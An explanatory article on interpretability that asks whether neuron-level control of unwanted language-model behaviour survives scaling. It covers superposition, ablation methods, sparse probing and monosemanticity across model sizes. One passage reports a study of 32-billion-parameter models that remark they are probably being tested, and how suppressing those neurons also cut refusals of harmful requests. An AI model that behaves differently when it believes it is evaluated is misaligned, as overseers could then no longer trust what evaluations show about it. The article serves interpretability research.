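# Does neuron-level control of unwanted behaviour survive as language models grow larger?

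## What a neuron is and how behaviour is controlled through it

Neuron-level control changes what a language model writes by adjusting the activity of selected units inside it while it runs. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It has thousands to millions of units, called neurons, and some respond to recognisable things such as French text, program code or an insult. If a few neurons drive a model's toxic language, turning them down should make the model less toxic without retraining.

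The size of the model may matter a good deal here. A larger model has more neurons, so it might have a separate one for each behaviour. But it also represents more properties of text, and if many properties share each neuron, turning one neuron down will disturb several things at once. Researchers have tested the idea in open models, whose internal weights anyone can download, with between 70 million and about 72 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

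### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers but does no computing itself. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

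Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then works on each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP, which typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step that rescales it to a standard size. In the plain form of the MLP, which the older GPT-2 models use, neuron $j$ computes

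$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\text{in}}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

The dot product is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points in the direction of the neuron's input weights $\mathbf{w}^{\text{in}}_j$, so the neuron works as a detector for that direction. The number $b_j$ shifts the detector's threshold. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ lets positive values through and maps negative ones to zero or nearly zero. Its output, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds $a_j \mathbf{w}_j$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is its write direction, a fixed vector stored in a matrix called the down-projection. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions, $\sum_j a_j \mathbf{w}_j$, plus a constant.

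Most current models use a gated form instead. The commonest version is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it out for a single neuron:

$$a_j = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}) \,(\mathbf{w}^{\text{in}}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

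Here the neuron's activation $a_j$ depends on two directions. The gate roughly determines whether the neuron is active, and the second factor sets how strongly and with which sign. The neuron still writes $a_j \mathbf{w}_j$, but $a_j$ can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its write direction from the stream. One neuron can therefore push the text in two opposite ways, depending on the context. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that about half of the MLP neurons in three larger models have negative activations on average, as do over 87% in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), a plain-form model whose nonlinearity dips slightly below zero. Zero is therefore not a neuron's default activation, which matters when someone tries to switch a neuron off.

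### Why neurons might mean something

A vector is a point in a space, and any set of axes can describe it, so we need an argument for giving special attention to the axes that correspond to neurons.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes any one coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted all those matrices to match, the numbers in the stream would change, but the model would compute exactly the same output.

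For neurons, however, rotating the inputs and undoing the rotation afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with inputs (1, −1) and the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by a quarter turn to (1, 1), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons during training, but stresses that this is not guaranteed.

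There is some direct evidence that the distinction between neurons and coordinates of the MLP's output matters in practice. The output coordinates come after the down-projection and have no nonlinearity of their own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. The sets of neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates.

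The theory fits the residual stream less well. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. But models they trained with random rotations at every read and write performed just as well, so a transformer does not need those special axes. They tentatively attributed the axes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its adjustments weight by weight. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, finding that a 12-million-parameter model trained with a simpler algorithm had no special axes in its stream.

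### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) requires that most people would recognise the property, while the *Toy Models* paper allows features that nobody yet understands.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found examples of both in seven models of the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron activates almost only on French text, with exceptions such as a French name in an English sentence. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M activates on the end of "prime factors", on "International Coven" and on many other unrelated phrases. In a run over 10 billion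 tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who checked only those 20 would have mistaken it for a detector of those words.

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. But Cammarata has proposed that many apparently unrelated triggers are related patterns over which the neuron has generalised, which would make the mixing less severe than it looks. This proposal motivated *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026).

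### Ways to intervene

A neuron's whole contribution is $a_j \mathbf{w}_j$, and the write direction $\mathbf{w}_j$ is fixed, so controlling the neuron means choosing a new value for $a_j$. Most published work uses one of four choices.

| Intervention | New activation | Effect where the neuron was already near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | Almost none |
| Replacing with the mean | $m_j$, its average over some reference text | Moves it to its average |
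| Damping | $\alpha a_j$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 | Almost none |
| Adding a dose | $a_j + t$ | Writes $t\,\mathbf{w}_j$ regardless |

Zeroing and mean replacement are both forms of ablation, used mainly to find out what a neuron was doing. Damping is gentler, and *Whispering Experts* (2024) applied a damping method called AURA to toxic language. Unlike these, a dose can produce a behaviour that nothing in the text prompted. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) used doses on single neurons to make Llama-3.1-8B multiply where it should add, and to make Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese instead of English. In most models, holding the neuron at a fixed value, which Liu calls pinning, moves the residual stream along the same line as a dose. The exceptions are Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, where a further normalisation rescales the MLP's output and caps the effect one neuron can have.

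Whether a study replaces a neuron's activation with zero or with its mean can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B which of two cities was a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their average from other capital questions barely changed the preference. These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant on which the answer depended. There was no sign that it removed knowledge of a specific capital, as the zeroing result alone would have suggested. Arora and colleagues also warn that zero may be an activation the rest of the model never receives in normal use. A study that reports only zeroing therefore deserves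 some suspicion, even if it includes a random control.

### What counts as success

The behaviour has to change more than it does when the experimenter treats an equal number of random neurons the same way. This is not enough on its own, because a model that produces gibberish also stops being toxic. Liu found that too small an intervention has no effect and too large an intervention makes the text repetitive, so each of Liu's tests includes an automatic check for coherence.

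The text therefore has to stay coherent, which is commonly measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model predicts ordinary text well, so a rise after an intervention signals damage. In one comparison, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* subtracts a toxicity direction from the model's internal state, which is steering with a direction rather than with neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.310, while log perplexity rose from 3.08 to 3.19. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell less, from 0.496 to 0.335, while log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.72, so perplexity itself more than doubled. Two models are too few to show a trend with size, but the toxicity scores alone would not have shown how much more perplexity rose in Llama.

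An intervention should also preserve the model's other abilities and its other behaviours, and the second is harder to achieve. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied 32-billion-parameter models that sometimes remark in their written reasoning that they are probably being tested. Replacing the activations of 5,000 neurons with their means cut the rate of such remarks from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the set of prompts, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect. Scores on general-ability tests did not change, but one of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, which those tests would not have detected. The selected neurons' write directions contained a component that promotes refusal, and preserving that component restored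 about half of the lost refusals.

Finally, the effect should hold on new prompts. The neurons that Feng and colleagues picked out on one set of prompts also worked on others. Those in Yavuz's second experiment transferred less well. It used two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "who is the main character?" switched the preferred answer from Scar to Simba, and the same method worked on 10 of 11 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B. Each set of neurons also worked on rewordings of its own question, but it had only about an eighth of the effect on a different question. A set that works on one question is not much use for reducing toxic language in general.

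### Four questions in one

Gurnee and colleagues count about 12,000 neurons in Pythia-70M and 524,000 in Pythia-6.9B. The 32-billion-parameter models of Feng and colleagues have 64 layers of 27,648 neurons each, or nearly 1.8 million in total. The layer sizes in *Whispering Experts* give about 1.4 million for MPT-30B and 2 million for Falcon-40B, but that paper's own totals are higher because it also counts the outputs of the down-projection as neurons. Whether neuron-level control survives in larger models is at least four separate questions, which may have different answers.

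One question is whether a single controlling neuron still exists in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed one French neuron in a 70-million-parameter model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8%. Zeroing one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the error by 0.2%. These results measure only the effect of removing a neuron. A neuron whose removal has little effect may still change the output when someone changes its activation by a large amount, as Liu did in an 8-billion-parameter model.

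Controlling a behaviour may take a small set of neurons rather than one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing any one of them has almost no effect, while removing all six usually disrupts the prediction. The number of neurons a behaviour needs may grow with the model even as their share of all neurons falls. For example, if a behaviour took 100 neurons in Pythia-70M and 1,000 in a 32-billion-parameter model, the count would rise tenfold but the share would fall from 0.8% to 0.06%. Feng and colleagues' 5,000 neurons are under 0.3% of the total.

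Even if a large model needs only a tiny share of its neurons for a behaviour, changing those neurons may have side effects because they may also contribute to other behaviours. In QwQ-32B, the neurons involved in refusal also contributed to other behaviours.

The neurons may also become harder to find as models grow. Testing 1.8 million neurons one at a time on a long list of prompts takes much more computation than testing 12,000, so researchers first rank them by a score that is quick to compute and test only the top of the ranking. If the score predicts a neuron's effect poorly, the search will miss neurons that do control the behaviour, and researchers won't be able to tell from the result whether such neurons were missed or don't exist.

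## Why one neuron carries several features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues explained why training produces superposition even though overlapping features interfere with one another. When features are rarely active, a network has a lower loss if it lets them overlap than if it leaves some of them out. They showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data, where they had chosen the features themselves and could read from the weights where each one ended up. This can't be done for every feature in a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of them.

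### Coverage against interference

Each input to the toy model is a list of $n$ feature values, $x_1$ to $x_n$. Most are zero and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector $\mathbf{h}$ with only $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i x_i \mathbf{f}_i, \qquad x'_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i)$$

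The vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training adjusts the directions to minimise the loss, which is the squared error on each feature weighted by that feature's importance $I_i$. In a real language model, a feature's importance would be how much it helps to predict text. The set-up assumes that there are more useful features than dimensions, that some features matter more than others, and that each is absent from most text. The last assumption seems safe for language, since very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

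To read feature $i$ back, the network takes the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{f}_i$:

$$\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} = |\mathbf{f}_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j)\, x_j$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with $\mathbf{f}_i$. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i (1 - |\mathbf{f}_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j)^2$$

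Representing a feature shrinks its part of the left-hand sum, but any overlap between features adds to the right-hand sum. In this linear case, representing more than $m$ features never reduces the total further, so the network represents the $m$ most important features at right angles to one another and drops the rest.

The ReLU makes some of the interference harmless. If a single feature is active and pushes the others' readings below zero, the ReLU sets those readings to zero, so there is no error. A slightly negative $b_i$ also removes small positive interference by pushing it below zero. Most of the remaining error comes from features that are active together, which seldom happens if each is rare.

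Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory. Two features must share one dimension, and each equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the network stores one feature and always guesses that the other is absent, its average squared error is $p$. It can instead store both in opposite directions, with a positive value meaning one feature and a negative value meaning the other. This fails only when both are active and cancel out, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. For features present 1% of the time, storing both cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Dropping one is better only if the features are present more than half the time.

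Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The changes between such arrangements were abrupt.

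### Which features get their own neuron

The hidden vector in that model, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so its dimensions are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with a ReLU on each hidden unit, using ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron responded to one feature. When they were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5% to 8%, eight features were spread over the five neurons, and every neuron responded to more than one. Below 5%, each of the ten features corresponded to a different pair of neurons.

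As features become active less often, the most important ones keep their own neurons longest. The loss multiplies any error on a feature by that feature's importance, so interference with important features raises the loss more. The same thing happened in a larger toy model, in which 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate rates of activity, the neurons for the most important features were monosemantic and the others were mixed. When features were active only 0.1% of the time, all the neurons were heavily mixed.

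Many neurons in this model had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. The main feature would produce nearly all of a neuron's strongest activations, and the others would appear only at weaker ones. This resembles neuron 111 in Pythia-70M, whose strongest activations are mostly on German text.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this pattern into a budget. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

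$$C_i = \frac{|\mathbf{f}_i|^4}{\sum_j (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the best network allocates capacity wherever a little more would reduce the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a simple network with a squaring nonlinearity. Their solution has a cutoff $\lambda$ that depends on the number of dimensions. Features with an importance above $\lambda$ get a full dimension, those between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions, and the network ignores the rest. Here $k$ is the kurtosis of the feature values, which increases as features become active less often. At $k = 21$, for example, features share dimensions if their importance is between a tenth of $\lambda$ and $\lambda$.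 If $k$ is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be mixed without superposition, so mixed neurons alone don't establish it. For example, two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The survey also describes experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which mixed neurons formed in networks that had enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. A larger model could therefore have mixed neurons even if it had room for every feature.

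### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows what this means for someone who wants to remove a feature. One of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found was a triangle, with three features in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another. Let the two dimensions be neurons and place the features at

$$\mathbf{f}_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad \mathbf{f}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{f}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

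The negative entries are possible because neurons in gated models can have negative activations. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2, so if only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the three readings are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, which recovers the feature perfectly. If all three features are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), and the output is the same as when no features are active.

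Suppose feature 2 is "this is an insult", feature 3 is "this is French", and a developer wants to remove insults. Zeroing neuron 2 turns $\mathbf{f}_2$ into (−1/2, 0), which cuts its squared length from 1 to 1/4. But $\mathbf{f}_3$ also becomes (−1/2, 0), so zeroing the neuron weakens the French feature just as much. The network can no longer distinguish the two features, because both readings are 1/4 whichever one is present.

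The alternative is to project out the direction of feature 2 by subtracting from $\mathbf{h}$ its component along $\mathbf{f}_2$. This removes the insult feature completely, but it also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other features, because their squared overlap with $\mathbf{f}_2$ is 1/4. If French is the only feature present, its reading falls from 1 to 3/4 and the other two readings are zero, so the network still detects French.

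| Intervention | Removed from feature 1 | Removed from feature 2 | Removed from feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero neuron 1 | all | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Zero neuron 2 | none | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Project out feature 2's direction | 1/4 | all | 1/4 |

Projecting out a direction is therefore more selective here than zeroing a neuron, but it also has side effects. The exception is feature 1, which lies along neuron 1, so the two operations are the same. A neuron works better as a control the more closely the feature lines up with it.

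Each row of the table adds up to 1.5, the number of features divided by the number of dimensions ($n/m$). Whenever unit-length features are spread evenly, removing any one direction removes a total of $n/m$ of their squared length. The developer can choose a direction that removes the target feature completely, which accounts for 1 of that total, but the rest has to come from other features.

### What changes with width

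The triangle exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, two random directions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$. That is about 0.002 at $d = 512$, the width of the residual stream in Pythia-70M, and about 0.0002 at $d = 4{,}096$, the width in Llama-3.1-8B. Projecting out one feature's direction in Llama's residual stream would remove, on average, about 0.02% of the squared length of each other feature, compared with 25% in the triangle.

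These small overlaps add up when there are many features. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the total overlap with any one direction is about 244. However, only features active on the current token interfere. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined squared interference along the target feature's direction is about 100/4,096, or 2.4% of what the target would contribute if it were fully active. This interference shrinks as models get wider, unless the number of simultaneously active features grows as fast as the width.

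Width does not help neuron-level control in the same way. If features are random directions in a layer of $d$ neurons, zeroing any single neuron removes on average $1/d$ of every feature's squared length, including the target's. The developer can pick the neurons where the target has its largest entries, but removing half of its squared length still takes about 12% of the neurons. In a layer of 4,096 neurons that is about 500, and zeroing them also removes about 12% of every other feature. Feng and colleagues nearly eliminated remarks about being tested with under 0.3% of the neurons in 32-billion-parameter models. The figures are not strictly comparable, because removing a behaviour is not the same as removing half of a feature, but the gap suggests that the features behind those remarks are much better aligned with neurons than random directions would be.

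Trained networks do not give features random directions, although all of these figures assume so to simplify the arithmetic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model like the one above on real word statistics, using 10,000 words from Wikipedia as the features. Words that occur together got similar directions, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". Related words clustered clearly with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

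If features in language models cluster like this, the average overlap is a poor guide to side effects. Removing insults would have little effect on most features but a much larger effect on a few related ones, such as anger or informal speech. Developers would also find these the hardest to do without, because a model that cannot represent anger will handle ordinary conversations badly. Making the model wider would reduce the side effects on these related features less than the $1/d$ rule implies.

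### Overlap and loss in real models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether falling overlap explains why larger models predict text better in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used the same kind of toy model with 10,240 features, varied its width from 8 to 1,024 dimensions, and controlled superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss roughly equalled the total frequency of the features it left out. How fast the loss fell with width therefore depended on how feature frequencies were distributed.

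Reversing the weight decay, so that it pushed every feature's direction towards length 1, produced strong superposition. The network then represented all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. An active feature $j$ adds $\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j$ to the reading of feature $i$, which makes a squared error of about $1/m$. The loss therefore fell roughly as $1/m$, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01 for three quite different frequency distributions.

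The more common features had longer directions than the rarer ones and overlapped less. The common features' overlaps were close to the smallest that geometry permits. About $m^2/2$ features were this well separated, far more than the number of dimensions.

Liu and colleagues then measured real models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the corresponding row of the output head, the matrix that produces the next-token scores. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the toy model's prediction.

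This is good evidence that wider models separate their token directions better, but weaker evidence about neurons, because the output head contains none and Liu and colleagues did not intervene on anything. Random directions would also have an overlap of $1/m$. A vocabulary is essentially fixed within a model family, so the number of features in these measurements stays the same as width grows, but the number of more abstract features, such as "this is an insult", can grow with the model. Shi and colleagues add that the matching exponents do not establish that overlap causes the fall in loss. To test that, someone would have to change the interference and see whether the loss changes too.

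### Two predictions for larger models

Whether neurons get cleaner or more mixed as models grow depends on what the models do with the extra room.

One prediction is that features multiply faster than neurons as models grow, so the average neuron carries more of them. The geometry allows this. If the $m^2/2$ rule from Liu and colleagues' toy model carried over, a 512-dimensional stream could hold about 131,000 well-separated features and a 4,096-dimensional one about 8.4 million. That is 64 times as many features for 8 times the width, while the number of neurons per layer usually grows only in proportion to width. Computing features takes more resources than storing them, but the known limit on computing them grows at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit for networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of outputs of the form "A and B are both present".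 With a fixed number of layers, the list can grow almost as fast as the square of the width.

The other prediction is that added capacity goes first to the most important features, which therefore get cleaner. In the solution of Scherlis and colleagues, more dimensions mean a lower cutoff $\lambda$. Some features that used to share then get a dimension to themselves, though others that the network used to ignore begin to share. The balance between these two movements depends on how steeply importance falls from one feature to the next. If it falls as a power of rank, as word frequencies do, their formula gives the same proportion of shared features at every width. If it falls faster, say by a fixed percentage at each rank, the number of shared features stays about constant while the number with their own dimension keeps growing, and mixing gradually becomes unusual. If the features that join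 are also rarer than the earlier ones, that pushes towards more sharing. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with scale, and these curves are what one would have to know to settle it from theory. (A feature with its own dimension may also still be spread over several neurons, so even the favourable case does not guarantee a neuron for each behaviour.)

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that a network of width $N$ learns the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is how often a feature's task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. Under this theory, widening the network adds rarer and less useful features. They then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and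 complex, and their activations also contained more of the tasks' features.

Huang and colleagues, however, use "interference" to mean that training updates for common tasks overwrite what a small model has just learned about a rare one, not that feature directions overlap. A large model soon learns the common tasks well enough that their updates become weak, so the rare task's features can build up from one example to the next. Their theoretical model is linear and gives each feature either a full dimension or none. It therefore supports the view that larger models have more features and that important ones come first, but it cannot show whether the added features share neurons with existing ones.

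Both predictions can be true, since some neurons can become more selective while the rest become less so. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in language models of up to 30 billion parameters.

Control depends more on the neurons behind a particular behaviour than on the average neuron, and a behaviour that matters to a developer may not be important in the sense used here, which is how much a feature reduces the loss on the training text. Knowing that a passage is in French improves the prediction of nearly every word in it, and French is common, so this feature should be among the first to get a neuron of its own. Insults are rarer, but they are predictable enough that a feature for them probably still reduces the loss a good deal. Remarks about being tested must be very rare in ordinary text. Later training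 can change the ranking. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests strongly favours a clean representation of harmfulness, even if harmfulness rarely came up before. But a rare, dangerous behaviour that no such training targets could still share its neurons with other features in a model large enough to have a separate neuron for French.

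## How neurons change as language models grow

Gurnee and colleagues used a method called sparse probing to find the neurons that represent a given feature in real models. They compared the results across model sizes to see whether neurons get cleaner or more mixed as models grow.

### Probing with a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French. Training the probe doesn't change the model. An ordinary linear probe gives every neuron in a layer a weight, adds up the weighted activations and predicts that the text has the property if the total is high enough. A sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ works well, one neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if the probe needs 50, the feature is spread across many neurons.

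A layer has too many possible sets of $k$ neurons to test them all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. They trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated this from 256 neurons down to one. They scored each probe on new text by its F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds):

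$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They did this for over 100 features in their seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). The features included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, capitalisation, and facts about people such as their occupation. On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, meaning fewer neurons were enough to detect them.

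The average combines quite different patterns. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser as models grew, and some of these features had a good single neuron only in the larger models. Representations of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models had the sparsest representations. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that even a small model represents the features that reduce the loss most, while rarer features have their own neuron only when the model has enough capacity, which agrees with the toy models.

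Features can also split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Suppose these three uses are equally common and each neuron detects its own use perfectly. As a detector of capitals, each neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The small model's single neuron would score 1. The larger model therefore seems to represent capitals less cleanly when judged by its best single neuron, even though its neurons have become more specific. A probe that used all three neurons ($k = 3$) would score 1 again.

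Superposition can produce the same scores. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B that respond to "social security", each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases. None of them identifies the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Checking which neurons are active together can help distinguish superposition from splitting. If the feature had split across the three neurons, only one should be active at a time, whereas in superposition all three are. But several neurons that each respond to only one feature can also be active together if the feature being studied is a combination, such as "living female soccer player", so this check doesn't settle every case.

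The difference affects how precisely a developer can control behaviour. If a neuron for insults split into neurons for slurs, mockery and threats, a developer would have more neurons to adjust but could turn down threats alone. If the insult feature were instead spread over several polysemantic neurons, which also respond to unrelated things, adjusting each one would have its own side effects.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. The probe detects a correlation in one labelled dataset, which may leave out whatever else activates the neuron. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the data to affect the score. Probes can also miss neurons that matter. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe needs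 only one of them, and turning down just that one may change little. Ablation is therefore a necessary follow-up. Zeroing a French neuron did far less damage in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neurons did at least as well in sparse probing as the features of eight transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen 3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2. According to the paper, however, probes can be accurate even when no single unit represents the concept. Bigrams, specific pairs of adjacent tokens, are a harder test. Neurons in ordinary dense models did not represent any of them monosemantically, but neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B matched 20.1% of them. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups and uses only some groups for each token. A model's design may therefore affect how monosemantic its neurons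 are, and comparing models of different designs by parameter count could be misleading.

### A score that falls with size

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) found that monosemanticity falls as models grow. They used six Pythia models, again from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but took 1,000 neurons at random from each model instead of searching for the best neurons for each feature.

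Their monosemanticity score measures how unusual a neuron's activation is on a given text. If the activation on text $i$ is $z_i$, and the neuron's activations over all the texts have mean $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, the score is

$$\phi(z_i) = \frac{(z_i - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

This score always averages about 1 over all texts. Suppose one text in nine is French, and a neuron is equally active on every French text and inactive on all others. Its average score on the French texts is then 8. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to language averages about 1 on the texts in each language.

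The texts came from three collections, labelled by natural language, programming language and document source, with nine labels in each. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues found the label with the highest average score. They compared the scores on texts with that label to the scores on all texts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. The statistic fell as the models grew, apart from an anomalous result for the 70-million-parameter model on programming languages. The average score on each neuron's highest-scoring label also fell.

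The score does track something real. Wang and colleagues used sparse probing to pick ten monosemantic neurons in each model, and these scored much higher on texts with their own feature than on other texts. But the score depends heavily on the labels. If the labels are languages, a neuron that responds only to dates, in any language, would average about 1 on every label and look like a thoroughly mixed neuron.

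Splitting can also lower the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, so if neurons become more specific as models grow, the statistic can fall even though no neuron has become more mixed. Suppose a neuron responds only to the tenth of the French texts that are about cooking. Its average score on French would still be about 9, but its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be 0.09, compared with 0.89 for the neuron that responds to all French texts. Splitting within a label does not explain why the average scores fell, but neurons for features that cut across the labels might.

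Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the datasets. In one test on the 70-million-parameter model, the share of the highest 1% of scores that came from texts outside the neuron's best label was 5.2% for natural languages, 21.8% for sources and 67% for programming languages. Their study is therefore good evidence that a random neuron in a larger Pythia model carries less information about which language a text is in, but weaker evidence that the neuron mixes unrelated features.

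They also found more false flags in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, and took this as evidence that the middle layers are the most polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues had found most of their dedicated neurons for languages and other contexts in the middle layers, and estimated that superposition is heaviest in the first quarter of the layers. Both could be right if the middle layers contain a few neurons that respond almost exclusively to one feature among many that respond to several.

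### Neurons that recur in other models

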